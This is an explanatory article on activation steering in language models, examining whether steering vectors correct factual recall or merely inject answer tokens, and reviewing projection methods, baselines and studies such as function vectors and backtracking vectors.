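*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li et al., 2023), the best-known attempt to steer models toward truthful answers, shifts activations along directions that separate true from false statements. Work in this line commonly multiplies the rate of true answers by the rate of informative answers, so that a model can't score well by refusing to answer. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev et al., 2026) reports this product and the share of true answers. Dividing the product by that share gives the share of informative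 answers. The figures below are for Mean-AcT applied to every token. Mean-AcT is an existing difference-of-means method that the paper uses as a baseline.

| Model | Steering | True | Informative | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 45% | 77.5% | 34.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | Mean-AcT | 55% | 67.5% | 37.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | None | 70% | 55% | 38.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Mean-AcT | 62.5% | 65% | 40.6% |

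In Llama, steering raised the share of true answers by 10 percentage points and lowered the share of informative answers by the same amount. With about 40 test questions, this corresponds to a rise from 18 to 22 true answers and a fall from 31 to 27 informative ones. The results would be the same if steering had only turned four false answers into "I have no comment". The number of answers that were both true and informative would not have changed, but the product of the two rates would still have risen, because it is calculated without counting how many answers are both.

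Other changes would fit these totals too, and four questions are too few to establish a tendency. Gemma's answers instead became more informative and less often true, and the product of the two rates also rose. In Llama, Pham and colleagues' method, which steers in a larger, nonlinear space, made answers more often true but less informative, much as Mean-AcT did, with 57.5 percent true and about 68 percent informative. Truthfulness gains therefore do not always come from vaguer answers, but a higher product is not good evidence that the model gets more facts right.

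Checking each answer individually and counting only those that are both true and informative avoids this problem. Listing the phrases that become more frequent under steering also helps. Converting the questions to multiple choice usually removes the option of saying nothing, but it reintroduces the answer letters.

### Vectors optimised to produce a text

Some researchers use no contrasting pairs and search for a vector by gradient descent, which adjusts it in small steps to make a chosen text more probable. The answer is then part of the objective itself. Suppose the researcher adds $\alpha v$ at the last token of "The capital of Australia is" and wants the token $t$, "Canberra". If we ignore changes in the normalisation scale $\rho$, each step moves $v$ in the direction

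$$\nabla_v \log p_t = \frac{\alpha}{\rho}\,(I + J)^{\top}\left(w_t - \sum_s p_s w_s\right)$$

where $p_s$ is the current probability of token $s$, $w_s$ is its output direction, and $J$ describes how the outputs of later layers respond to the addition. The identity matrix $I$ represents the direct route. On that route, each step moves the vector toward the output direction of "Canberra" and away from those of the tokens that the model currently favours, such as "Sydney". The $J$ term adds whatever later layers can contribute. The objective rewards any change that makes "Canberra" more probable, so it gives no preference to a vector that restores recall.

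Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, showed that a steering vector can encode a whole sentence. For each English sentence they tested, they started from a random vector and optimised it to make GPT-2 produce the sentence, given only the vector and a beginning-of-text token. With the vector in the middle layers, GPT-2 reproduced sentences of up to 128 tokens almost perfectly. At layer 6, the word-overlap score (BLEU, where 100 is a perfect match) was 100 with the vector at every position and 99.8 with it at the first position only.

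A single answer contains far less information than a steering vector can hold. Subramani and colleagues estimate that a 128-word text takes up 896 bytes, while their vector takes up 1,536. Steering vectors in current models are usually longer, so they have ample room for an answer as well as, or instead of, a general way of answering.

The same vectors almost completely failed, scoring 6.7, when Subramani and colleagues added them just before the unembedding. The researchers found this somewhat surprising and suggested that too little of the model remains above that point. The direct route could also explain the failure, because a fixed vector added at the end of the model changes a given token's logit by the same amount at every position, apart from normalisation, while a sentence needs different words at different positions. A one-word answer doesn't need this variation, so it is still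 easy to inject "Canberra" at the last layer.

A vector can therefore determine an entire text and still depend on later layers to produce it. When Subramani and colleagues tried sentences with shuffled words, GPT-2 reproduced them less well than the originals, and it did worst on random tokens. The vector relies on what GPT-2 has learned about English, but the particular sentence comes from the optimisation.

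They also made a more general vector by optimising one vector for each of 100 positive and 100 negative restaurant-review sentences, then subtracting the negative average from the positive one. Adding this general vector to the vector for "the desserts were very bland" made GPT-2 write "the desserts were very tasty". Averaging largely removed what was specific to each sentence and kept what the positive ones had in common.

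More recent work often optimises a vector on a single example, an approach Dunefsky and Cohan described in 2025. With only one target, averaging cannot separate the general behaviour from the particular words, so the vector has to be tested on other prompts to find out whether it does anything more general.

In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) compared steering vectors built from different texts, though not on factual answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue that pointed to a wrong option, such as the opinion of a Stanford professor, and steered them to mention the cue in their written reasoning. One vector was optimised towards target texts that acknowledged the particular cue. Another was optimised towards a single fixed text in which the model decides to consider the hints in the problem,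 without naming a cue. They also built two vectors from contrasting texts.

In Gemma-3 12B, all four vectors raised the rate of acknowledgement by 24 to 28 percentage points on the MMLU benchmark. In the two smaller models, the effect was mostly close to zero. The vector with the general target also worked in Gemma-3 12B, which suggests that steering did more than repeat the words of a target text, since the cue had to come from the prompt. However, if the model that judged the results counted a general remark about hints as an acknowledgement, the target text alone could have raised the score.

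Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether steering just pushed the model toward the cued answer. On MMLU, the contrastive vector hardly changed how often Gemma-3 12B chose that answer (from 32 to 35 percent of questions), but it cut the share of those choices made without mentioning the cue from 31 to 5 percent. Contrastive vectors built for one cue worked about as well on other cues. They analysed transfer only for the contrastive vectors, although this check is most needed for the optimised ones.

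### Keeping the answer out of the vector

For letters and labels, the safest remedy is to use every question twice, with the options in both orders. The letter difference then cancels within each question, even if it varies between questions, as long as swapping the options doesn't change it. With "Yes" and "No", each true statement needs to be paired with a false one, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia" with "Sydney is the capital of Australia". Given the results of Tan and colleagues, test results still need to be reported separately for each letter, even when the training set is balanced.

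Factual vectors need prompts with many different answers, like the worked examples researchers use for function vectors. Varying the answers removes most of the push toward any one capital, for example, but not the push toward capitals in general. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' log-odds show the size of both effects. Suppose each positive prompt makes its own answer eight times as probable as it is after the negative prompts. If every positive prompt has the answer "Canberra", its log-odds are the logarithm of 8, or about 2.1. With 50 prompts and 50 different capitals, each capital gets a fiftieth of that, about 0.04. But if every positive prompt also makes all the other capitals 1.5 times as probable, each capital gains roughly another 0.4, and adding more countries doesn't reduce this.

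A better contrast has the same answers on both sides. "The capital of France is" and "The largest city in France is" both lead to "Paris", and in many other countries the capital is also the largest city. If the model answers both prompts correctly, subtracting one activation from the other removes most of the push toward "Paris" and leaves the difference between the two relations. Some preference for capitals may remain, because other capitals can still be more probable after the first prompt than after the second. The researcher can then test the vector on Australia and Turkey, where the two answers differ.

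Recording activations before the answer appears does not reliably keep the answer out of the vector. At the last token of "The capital of Australia is", the model is about to output "Canberra", and late layers at that position largely determine the next token. Activations from middle layers should contain less of the answer, because in Agarwal's experiments the relation took effect well before the specific answer did.

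Finally, the test set should hold out answers as well as prompts. Tan et al. and Adarsh et al. tested their vectors on new questions, but the answers were the same letters and label words used in training, so a vector that injects those tokens can pass. Similarly, if the training set includes "The capital of Australia is", then "Australia's capital city is" tests a new prompt with the same answer. If a researcher leaves every prompt about Australia out of the training pairs and the vector still produces "Canberra", it did not get that token from an Australian example, although it may still favour the names of capitals.

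## Projecting the vector onto the vocabulary

The training pairs show which answers could have entered a vector. A researcher can find out which ones did by calculating how strongly the vector promotes each token through the direct route. The method comes from the *logit lens*, which the blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020. The logit lens applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to an activation from an earlier layer, as if the model ended there, and ranks the tokens by their logits. The same calculation works on a steering vector because it is in the same space as the activations.

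### The calculation

1. Apply the gain of the final normalisation to the unembedding rows, which gives the output directions $w_t$.
2. Take the dot product of $v$ with every $w_t$.
3. Subtract the average over all $V$ tokens in the vocabulary:

$$s_t = w_t \cdot v - \frac{1}{V}\sum_{j=1}^{V} w_j \cdot v$$

4. Look up the score and rank of the correct answer, the wrong answer, and other answers of the same types.

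Step 3 removes any shift that all tokens share, so a positive score means the vector favours the token more than it favours the average token.

For the Australian example, step 4 covers "Canberra" and "Sydney", other capitals such as "Ankara", and other largest cities such as "Istanbul". The other capitals are included because a vector that promotes all capitals would also give "Canberra" a high score. The lowest-ranked tokens matter too, because a vector can correct the answer by lowering "Sydney" until "Canberra" comes first.

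Some papers, including *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) and *SV-Detect* (2026), apply the whole final normalisation to the vector. With RMS normalisation, this only divides every score by the root mean square of $v$. The ranks stay the same, and the scores become the logits that the model approaches at very large strengths. But the scores no longer depend on the vector's length, so they can't show how far the vector moves the logits at the strength actually used. The older LayerNorm also adds a learned bias, which researchers should leave out because it changes each token's score by the same amount whatever the vector is.

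### Rank, dot product or cosine

Multiplying the dot product by the strength and dividing by the final scale $\rho$ gives the direct effect on the logits. At a strength of 1 and a scale of 8, dot products of 24 for "Canberra" and −8 for "Sydney" give the logit changes of +3 and −1 that corrected the Australian answer in the earlier example.

Ranks are easier to compare between models than scores, but they don't show how large the scores are. Some token always ranks first, even when the vector is too short to change any answer. Ranks also exaggerate differences between tokens in the middle of the list, where thousands have almost the same score.

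Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so it measures only how closely their directions agree. This helps because tokens with unusually long unembedding rows can have high dot products with many different vectors. But cosines are usually small and hard to judge by eye. For vectors trained at the last layer, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* reports a highest cosine of 0.37 in a Qwen model, with the token "To", but only 0.12 in Llama-3.1-8B. Even 0.12 is probably above chance, because the highest of about 128,000 cosines with a random vector of Llama's width would be about 0.07 if the output directions were spread evenly.

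The dot product is therefore the best measure for judging whether the direct effect could have corrected an answer. The rank is a useful summary, and the cosine is useful for comparing vectors of different lengths.

### Spelling variants and longer answers

A vocabulary often contains several versions of a word, with or without a capital letter or a leading space. After "The capital of Australia is", the model normally outputs the version with a leading space, so that version is the one to look up first. If several versions are plausible, the researcher can average their scores, weighting each by the probability the unsteered model gives that token. For small shifts, this weighted average gives the change in the logarithm of their total probability. A simple average gives rare versions too much influence.

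Answers that span several tokens need more care. If a tokenizer splits "Canberra" into "Can" and "berra", a high score for "Can" may also reflect "Canada" or the verb "can". "New Delhi" shares its first token with "New York" and "New Zealand". Billa suggests three approaches: use the first token if it is distinctive, repeat the measurement at each step of the answer, or add up the probability of all tokens that fit. The first approach can pick the wrong token. Mistral's tokenizer encodes a digit as a space marker followed by the digit, so Billa's code at first looked up the marker instead of the answer.

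### What counts as a high score

Researchers need baselines because no fixed score or cosine counts as a match in every model. The simplest baseline is a set of random vectors with the same norm as $v$. If "Canberra" scores higher with $v$ than with any of 1,000 random vectors, chance alignment is an unlikely explanation.

Random vectors are too easy a test, though, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and those directions may correspond to higher scores for particular tokens whatever the prompts are about. For a better baseline, the researcher keeps the activations but shuffles the labels, assigning the training prompts to the positive and negative sets at random, then calculates a new difference of means and repeats this many times. With matched pairs, the researcher instead reverses the sign of each pair's difference at random. Vectors from shuffled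 labels tend to be short because their differences average out, so the researcher needs to rescale them to the length of $v$ before comparing directions.

Nadaf shows how a result can mislead without this kind of control, though for trained classifiers rather than steering vectors. A small network learned to predict an object's colour from a model's activations, and the right colour was among its top ten guesses 82 to 88 percent of the time. Another network, trained on shuffled answers, did at least as well on every model, because there were so few colours that guessing the common ones was enough.

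The table gives invented scores for four vectors, in standard deviations of a shuffled-label baseline.

| Token | Pushes one answer | Pushes capitals | Lowers the wrong answer | No clear match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | +9 | +6 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Sydney | −1 | +0.3 | −8 | −0.7 |
| Ankara | +0.6 | +5 | −0.2 | +0.9 |
| Istanbul | +0.8 | +0.2 | −0.4 | −0.3 |

The first three vectors could all correct the Australian answer by the direct route, but only the second could also correct the Turkish answer that way.

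Researchers should choose which tokens to check before looking at the scores. In a vocabulary of 256,000, some tokens will always score far above the rest, and it is easy to invent an explanation for a few of them. Others score high for no meaningful reason. Lee and colleagues note that some tokens hardly occur in the training data, so their directions probably stay close to their random starting values.

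A list of top tokens can still reveal something unexpected. Rimsky and colleagues built vectors from answer letters to make Llama models prefer immediate rewards, and Lee and colleagues later projected these vectors onto the vocabulary. The tokens they print include "straightforward" and "simpler" near the top and, for vectors from a late layer, "wait" and "delay" at the opposite end. None of the printed tokens is an answer letter, which suggests that balancing the letters had worked. But many vectors have no readable list. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), a vector for safe behaviour had top tokens related to caution in several languages, while vectors for other tasks did not appear interpretable. *SV-Detect* also warns that readings from any single layer are noisy, so neighbouring layers are worth checking.

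### Billa's test of projection as a predictor

Billa tested how well the logit lens predicts whether steering will work. The main experiment used families of prompts with two possible one-token answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia", or "solid" and "liquid". Each answer had about 88 prompts, in four wordings. For each family, Billa chose one answer as the target, built a difference-of-means vector toward it, and applied the vector to the prompts with the other answer. Billa measured success by the rise in the target token's probability.

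The first predictor is the share of prompts on which the logit lens, applied to the unsteered activation, ranks the correct answer first, so it doesn't involve the vector. Across 24 families and five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, this share, at the layer where it peaked, had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. The second predictor is the projection of the vector onto the target token. Its correlation with the effect was 0.73 in Gemma-2-2B, 0.78 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.84 in Pythia-2.8B.

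Here are some of the results for Gemma-2-2B, which has about 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary:

| Family | Logit-lens accuracy | Target's rank in the projection | Vector length | Rise in target's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe / Asia | 0.41 | 3 | 112.5 | 0.198 |
| metal / wood | 0.38 | 1 | 132.8 | 0.167 |
| solid / liquid | 0.21 | 1 | 117.2 | 0.146 |
| mammal / bird | 0.42 | 8 | 57.8 | 0.132 |
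| singular / plural | 0.14 | 1 | 38.4 | 0.050 |
| even / odd | 0.27 | 15,198 | 13.9 | 0.006 |
| natural / artificial | 0.00 | 220,916 | 2.4 | 0.000 |

The vectors with almost no effect were short, and their targets ranked low in the projection. A high rank alone was not enough for a large effect. The singular/plural vector's target ranked first, but the vector was fairly short and raised the target's probability by only 5 percentage points.

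Families where the logit lens never finds the answer and steering does nothing raise the correlation because they cluster at zero. Among families with a peak accuracy above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models. These figures come from 9 to 14 families per model, so the prediction is less certain for small models than the headline range suggests.

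Accuracy and steering both increase toward the end of the model, so depth could also explain some of the relationship between them across layers. In a separate analysis of five broader families, such as arithmetic and geography, the correlation across layers was 0.78. Controlling for layer number reduced it to 0.51 (on a slightly different measure), so depth probably doesn't explain all of it.

Billa discusses two exceptions. In one, the even/odd family, the logit lens often showed the right answer, but the vector barely changed the output. This is because the target "odd" ranked only about 13,000th or 15,000th in the vector's projection (the paper gives both figures). The answer was readable from the model's activations on individual prompts, but the average difference between the two groups didn't point toward the token. This is a good reason to project the vector itself and not rely on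 logit-lens accuracy alone.

The other exception, "he" and "she", is less convincing. Billa reports a rise of only 0.012 despite a projection toward "she", and says the target's initial probability of about 0.4 left little room for improvement. But a given logit shift changes a probability most when the probability starts near one half. A shift of 1 relative to all other tokens raises a probability of 0.4 to about 0.64, but raises 0.05 only to about 0.13. The paper's own table of families also gives a rise of 0.151 for this pair, which would be one of the larger effects and, if that figure is right, would mean the pair is not an exception.

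The experiment's definition of success limits what it can show about factual correction. A vector counted as effective if it made one fixed token more likely on prompts where that token was wrong, such as "Europe" as the answer for a place in Asia. The demonstration that made a model name Paris as the capital of England follows the same design. Billa was therefore studying injection, though without using that term, and found that projection predicts it well. None of the vectors had to make a model choose the right answer across prompts whose answers differ.

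Billa's explanation also leaves out most of what later layers could do. It assumes that the logits after steering are roughly the old logits plus the vector's projection. That is plausible near the end of the model, where steering worked in these experiments. Vectors added at the middle layer had almost no effect on the broader families. A strong projection in a late layer is therefore good evidence that a vector can inject the answer, but the experiment provides little evidence about vectors that work from earlier layers. Nadaf found that function vectors can work from earlier layers even when their projections are incoherent, which conflicts with any general rule that a working vector must project to its target.

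### A vector that does not project to its words

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied an earlier-layer vector that did have an effect. The target behaviour was *backtracking*, in which a reasoning model abandons a line of thought and tries another, often after writing "Wait".

 A vector that produces more backtracking might only be raising the logit of "Wait", and the researchers tested this directly.

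DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned for reasoning, generated reasoning texts for 300 prompts, and GPT-4o labeled the sentences that backtrack. Each steering vector was the average activation from 8 to 13 tokens before each backtracking sentence, minus the average over all sentences. The most effective vectors came from around layer 10 of 32. A vector computed from the original Llama's activations worked about as well in the reasoning model as one computed from the reasoning model's own activations, and the two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

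Ward and colleagues measured projection by averaging the dot products between the vector and the unembedding rows of words such as "wait" and "but", in all their spellings. The layer-10 vector from the original Llama had no significant positive projection onto these words. Vectors from later layers did, but they were less effective at steering. Directly boosting the "Wait" token therefore can't explain why the layer-10 vector worked best.

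The measurement is fairly rough. The formula leaves out the gain of the final normalisation and doesn't subtract the vocabulary average. By the paper's description, it also averages over every token that contains "wait" or "but". Taken literally, that would include "button" and "attribute", which could hide a push toward "Wait" itself. Checking the main spellings separately would be a stronger test.

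Other evidence in the paper supports the same conclusion. If the vector pushed directly on the output tokens, it should raise the same tokens in the original Llama, provided the final weights are similar, but it didn't cause backtracking there. However, a model that almost never writes "Wait" may need a larger push before the word appears. In the reasoning model, the vector also had a much larger effect than several controls, including vectors from other kinds of reasoning step. Random noise increased the use of "Wait" somewhat, which is another reason to include random vectors when measuring both the steering effect and the projection.

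Even so, the result rules out only a direct injection. The vector could still cause later layers to produce "Wait" in every context without changing how the model reasons. The main measure of backtracking can't distinguish this from real backtracking, because it counts the words "wait" and "hmm". Without steering, GPT-4o classified 63 percent of the sentences containing "wait" as backtracking, compared with 48 percent at the highest strength in that comparison. Some of the additional "waits" may therefore not mark a real change of approach, although the researchers read examples themselves and judged about 83 percent overall to be real backtracking.

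### Early and late layers

The meaning of the projection depends on the layer where the vector is added. At the last layer, it gives the vector's whole effect on the logits, apart from normalisation. In the last few layers, a strong match with "Canberra" supports injection, while the lack of a match is good evidence against direct injection. The strength of the evidence depends on whether the score is large enough to close the gap between the two answers.

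A vector added at an early layer may inject the answer token even if its projection doesn't match that token, because later layers can turn the vector into a constant push toward "Canberra". A strong match at an early layer is also harder to interpret, because later layers may cancel the vector's direct effect or add a larger one.

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* that a vector can make a model say a word without matching that word's token direction. They tried several methods of making four models mention a chosen word, such as "yoga" or "coffee", in response to 210 open-ended prompts. One edited activations along directions derived from the logit lens, and another used directions from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits activations into learned features. The logit lens edits generally worked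 best, but the two methods' directions were nearly orthogonal even when both succeeded. The autoencoder's directions were more similar to contrastive steering vectors.

Bhalla and colleagues derived their token directions from an approximate inverse of the unembedding matrix, not from its rows, so a direction orthogonal to theirs could still have some direct effect on the word. Even so, the comparison is a reason not to treat low similarity to a token direction as proof that a vector contains a general ability.

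### Lenses that allow for later layers

The *tuned lens* is meant to make early activations more readable. It applies a trained correction at each layer so that the corrected activation predicts the model's final output. To apply it to a steering vector, a researcher uses the correction's matrix and leaves out its constant term. Billa compared the two lenses on Gemma-2-2B by steering at the layer where each had the highest accuracy. In four of the five broader families, steering at the plain logit lens's layer produced at least 99.7 percent of the best possible effect, while steering at the tuned lens's layer produced between −2 and 88 percent. The tuned lens identified the best layer only for geography, where the plain lens's accuracy was highest at the last layer and steering there had almost no effect. When Billa excluded the last layer, the plain lens did well for geography too. Billa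 argues that the plain lens does better because it uses the same final weights that read the steering vector. The tuned lens may also give false matches, since it is trained on correlations. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), critics have found that it tends to skip intermediate concepts and show the final answer. A tuned-lens match with "Canberra" might therefore mean only that similar activations often come before "Canberra", not that adding the vector would produce it.

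Gurnee and colleagues introduced the *Jacobian lens* in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to measure influence on the output instead. It calculates how a small change at one layer alters the final residual stream, and averages this over many prompts and positions. If $\bar{J}_\ell$ is the average, the score of a token is

$$w_t \cdot \bar{J}_\ell\, v$$

before subtracting the vocabulary mean. The plain projection is the special case in which $\bar{J}_\ell$ is the identity matrix and later layers don't respond. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses the Jacobian lens in this way, ranking tokens by how well a direction matches each one's Jacobian-lens vector.

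This could reveal an early vector that later layers translate into "Canberra". However, the calculation holds for small changes, and steering often makes large ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, adds that the lens still works mainly with single tokens and is most informative in intermediate layers, roughly 38 to 92 percent of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. Averaging over prompts may also understate the effect of factual vectors. A vector that raises "Canberra" on Australian prompts and "Ankara" on Turkish ones might get only a small score for each, because most of the prompts in the average are about neither country.

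## Applying the vector to prompts with a different correct answer

Projecting a vector onto the vocabulary shows only its direct effect. Running the steered model also shows how later layers respond, but it can only reveal an injection of "Canberra" on prompts where "Canberra" is the wrong answer.

### Choosing the prompts

Researchers usually split their data by question. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, for example, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) built vectors from half of each dataset and measured how far they changed the logit gap between the wanted and unwanted options on the other half. An injected option token can pass such a test, as with Tan and colleagues' letters. The paper's main finding is that steering works better when the positive and negative activations lie far apart relative to the spread within each group (a correlation of 0.76 over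 six models and 38 datasets). An injection could score well on that measure too, because prompts that all lead to "Paris" should separate cleanly from prompts that all lead to "London".

A split by answer puts every prompt with the answer "Canberra" in the same set, whether the question is about Australia's capital or where its parliament meets. Answers that begin with the same token, such as "New Delhi" and "New York", also need to stay together. The researcher should use a third set of answers to choose the layer and strength, because picking the best of several hundred settings on the test set overstates any vector's effect.

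The test set needs four kinds of prompt:

- *The same error with another answer.* On the Turkish prompt, a repair should change "Istanbul" to "Ankara".
- *Questions the model already gets right.* The unsteered model names Paris as the capital of France. Some of these prompts should be close calls, where a small push could change the answer.
- *The same subject with another question.* "The largest city in Turkey is" should still give "Istanbul".
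- *Unrelated prompts.* "Water is made of hydrogen and" has nothing to do with cities.

The number of different answers matters more than the number of prompts. A hundred prompts about five countries test only five answers, and rewordings of one question tend to succeed or fail together.

### Which logits to measure

Braun, like Tan and colleagues, measures steering by the logit gap between two answer tokens. The natural pair for the Turkish prompt is "Ankara" and "Istanbul", but a vector that only raises "Canberra" leaves their gap unchanged and would appear to have no effect. The researcher should therefore record the logits of the correct answer ("Ankara"), the old target ("Canberra") and a wrong answer of the same type, such as "Lima". The table shows invented logit changes on the Turkish prompt for three vectors that would all correct the Australian answer.

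| What the vector raises | Ankara (correct) | Canberra (old target) | Lima (another capital) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0 | +3 | 0 |
| All capitals | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| The capital of the country in the prompt | +3 | 0 | 0 |

Real vectors may combine these effects. If a vector raises "Ankara" by 1 and "Canberra" by 4, it clearly favours its old target, "Canberra". The researcher also needs to measure the change in "Lima", a capital that is neither answer, to find out whether "Ankara" rose because the prompt is about Turkey or because the vector raises every capital.

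Because the final normalisation also rescales every logit, the researcher should subtract the rescaled old logit, in the notation used earlier:

$$\Delta_t(x) = z_t(\alpha) - \frac{\rho(0)}{\rho(\alpha)}\, z_t(0)$$

Here $\Delta_t(x)$ is the sum of the direct and downstream effects on token $t$ for prompt $x$.

### Why an unchanged answer proves little

Suppose the vector has the same constant effect as before: it adds 3 to "Canberra", takes 1 from "Sydney" and leaves other tokens alone.

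| Country | Logits without steering | "Canberra" with steering | Answer without steering | Answer with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Sydney 12, Canberra 10.5 | 13.5 | Sydney | Canberra |
| Turkey | Istanbul 12, Ankara 10.5, Canberra 2 | 5 | Istanbul | Istanbul |
| France | Paris 16, Canberra 4 | 7 | Paris | Paris |
| New Zealand | Wellington 9.5, Canberra 8 | 11 | Wellington | Canberra |

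The vector injects "Canberra" as strongly on the French prompt as on the Australian one. The French answer stays right only because "Paris" started 12 points ahead, so the unchanged answer does not rule out token injection. On the New Zealand prompt, "Canberra" started only 1.5 points behind, and the same injection makes the answer wrong. The model gets two of the four countries right both with and without steering.

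Lowering the vector's strength can hide the injection. At 45 percent of the original strength, the logit for "Canberra" rises to 11.85 on the Australian prompt and the logit for "Sydney" falls to 11.55, so the model still answers correctly. On the New Zealand prompt, "Canberra" reaches only 9.35, just below "Wellington". The model now gets three of the four countries right, and the vector hasn't made any correct answer wrong. A researcher looking for the most corrections with the fewest side effects would choose a strength near this one. The injection is still visible in the logits, because "Canberra" rises by 1.35 on every prompt.

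Billa's Paris vector produced the New Zealand pattern in a real model, making Gemma-2-2B complete "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France".

Unrelated prompts mainly reveal general damage. Billa ran 50 of them and measured side effects by KL divergence, which is how much steering changes the model's probabilities over the whole vocabulary. A pure injection can have a very low divergence. If "Canberra" has a probability of one in a million on a prompt about water, adding 3 to its logit raises that to about 20 in a million, and the divergence stays below 0.0001. The change in the "Canberra" logit itself is more useful. If that logit also rises by about 3 on the prompt about water, the vector's effect on it doesn't depend on the question.

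### What a constant shift can and cannot do

A constant shift adds some amount $s_t$ to token $t$ on every prompt. It therefore changes the gap between "Ankara" and "Canberra" by $s_{\text{Ankara}} - s_{\text{Canberra}}$ whether the prompt is about Turkey or Australia. Whatever helps the right answer on one prompt hurts the right answer on the other by the same amount. If we add up the two changes, each counted in favour of that prompt's own correct answer, they cancel:

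$$\left[\Delta_{\text{Ankara}}(\text{Turkey}) - \Delta_{\text{Canberra}}(\text{Turkey})\right] + \left[\Delta_{\text{Canberra}}(\text{Australia}) - \Delta_{\text{Ankara}}(\text{Australia})\right] = 0$$

The sum is zero for a vector that raises only "Canberra" (−3 and +3) and for one that raises all capitals equally (0 and 0). It is 6 for a vector that raises each country's own capital by 3. An average clearly above zero over many pairs of countries is therefore good evidence that the vector's effect depends on the prompt, since a general push toward capitals would not raise the average.

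A constant shift can imitate accuracy much more easily, because it can raise every capital above words that aren't answers without distinguishing between capitals. Suppose a researcher gives a model only the text "Turkey:". The model might give "a" a logit of 13, "Ankara" 11 and "Lima" 4. After "Peru:", it might give "the" 13, "Lima" 11.5 and "Ankara" 3.5. A vector that adds 3 to every capital's logit then makes the model output "Ankara" for Turkey and "Lima" for Peru. The model already ranked the right capital above the others, and the vector only moved capitals ahead of filler words.

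An equal push on all capitals doesn't change their ranking, so it can't get more answers right than choosing the capital with the highest unsteered logit for each prompt. If steering does no better than that, a push toward capitals is enough to explain its accuracy. A constant shift that differs between capitals may do slightly better, for instance by offsetting a general preference for famous cities.

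A second control accounts for steering that shifts some tokens' logits more than others. For each test prompt, the researcher averages the change in each token's logit over the *other* test prompts and adds these averages to the unsteered logits. If this average shift also produces the right answer, no prompt-dependent effect is needed to explain that answer.

### Function vectors

Function vectors are the classic example of a single vector that produces many different right answers. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built them from the outputs of attention heads. They gave a model prompts with worked examples of a task, such as country names followed by their capitals, and averaged each head's output at the last token. They then shuffled the answers among the examples so that the prompts no longer showed the task, replaced one head's output at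 a time with its average from the unshuffled prompts, and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the heads that raised it most, 10 in GPT-J and 100 in Llama 2 70B.

The researchers added each vector at the last token, about a third of the way through the model. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks: capitals, antonyms, English-to-French translation, capitalisation, past tenses and plurals.

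| Model | Query alone | Query with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures count only queries that the model answers correctly after ten proper examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector can trigger. On 34 further tasks, adding the vector to a prompt containing only the query gave 46.1 percent accuracy in GPT-J and 74.2 percent in Llama 2 70B.

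Injecting one fixed answer could not produce these results. A push toward the right type of answer could still explain part of the gain on queries alone, where little in the prompt indicates that the answer should be a capital. It is a weaker explanation for the shuffled prompts, because their examples already pair countries with capitals, though the wrong ones, and the vector still more than doubled GPT-J's accuracy. That comparison somewhat favours the method, since the researchers had selected the heads by their effect on prompts of this kind.

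The antonym vector provides better evidence that the vector does more than promote a type of answer. When the prompt said that a word "can be understood as a synonym for", GPT-J gave an antonym within five tokens 2.4 percent of the time without the vector and 52.7 percent of the time with it. Synonyms and antonyms are largely the same type of word, so a general push toward adjectives wouldn't favour the antonym. But the vector also made the model do the opposite of what the prompt asked. A function vector for capitals might likewise make a model name Ankara when asked for the largest city in Turkey, which would make it a poor way to repair recall.

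When Todd and colleagues projected their function vectors onto the vocabulary, they often found possible answers to the task. This information was not enough to rebuild a working function vector, so the vectors must also contain something that a list of favoured words leaves out. The vectors also became much less effective in late layers. A vector that acted directly on the logits would still work there, so the results in earlier layers must depend largely on how later layers process the vector.

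### Nadaf's larger study

In April 2026, Nadaf tested function vectors on 12 tasks, using the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. Each vector was the average activation on 15 prompts with five worked examples each, minus the average on the same 15 queries without examples. Nadaf added the vector to the model's activations on 50 prompts without examples, tried each layer and strengths from 0.5 to 5, and reported the best result.

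For comparison, Nadaf applied the logit lens to unsteered prompts and counted how often the first token of the correct answer ranked in the top ten. The results for capitals vary widely. The steering column averages over eight wordings of the question, and the lens column shows results for the best layer.

| Model | No steering | Five examples | Steering | Logit lens, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
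| Llama base | 8% | 84% | 66.5% | 5.6% |
| Llama instruct | 14% | 86% | 92.0% | 33.3% |
| Gemma base | 42% | 100% | 93.0% | 93.3% |
| Gemma instruct | 53% | 100% | 98.2% | 82.2% |
| Mistral base | 14% | 18% | 24.0% | 30.0% |
| Mistral instruct | 2% | 10% | 26.5% | 5.6% |

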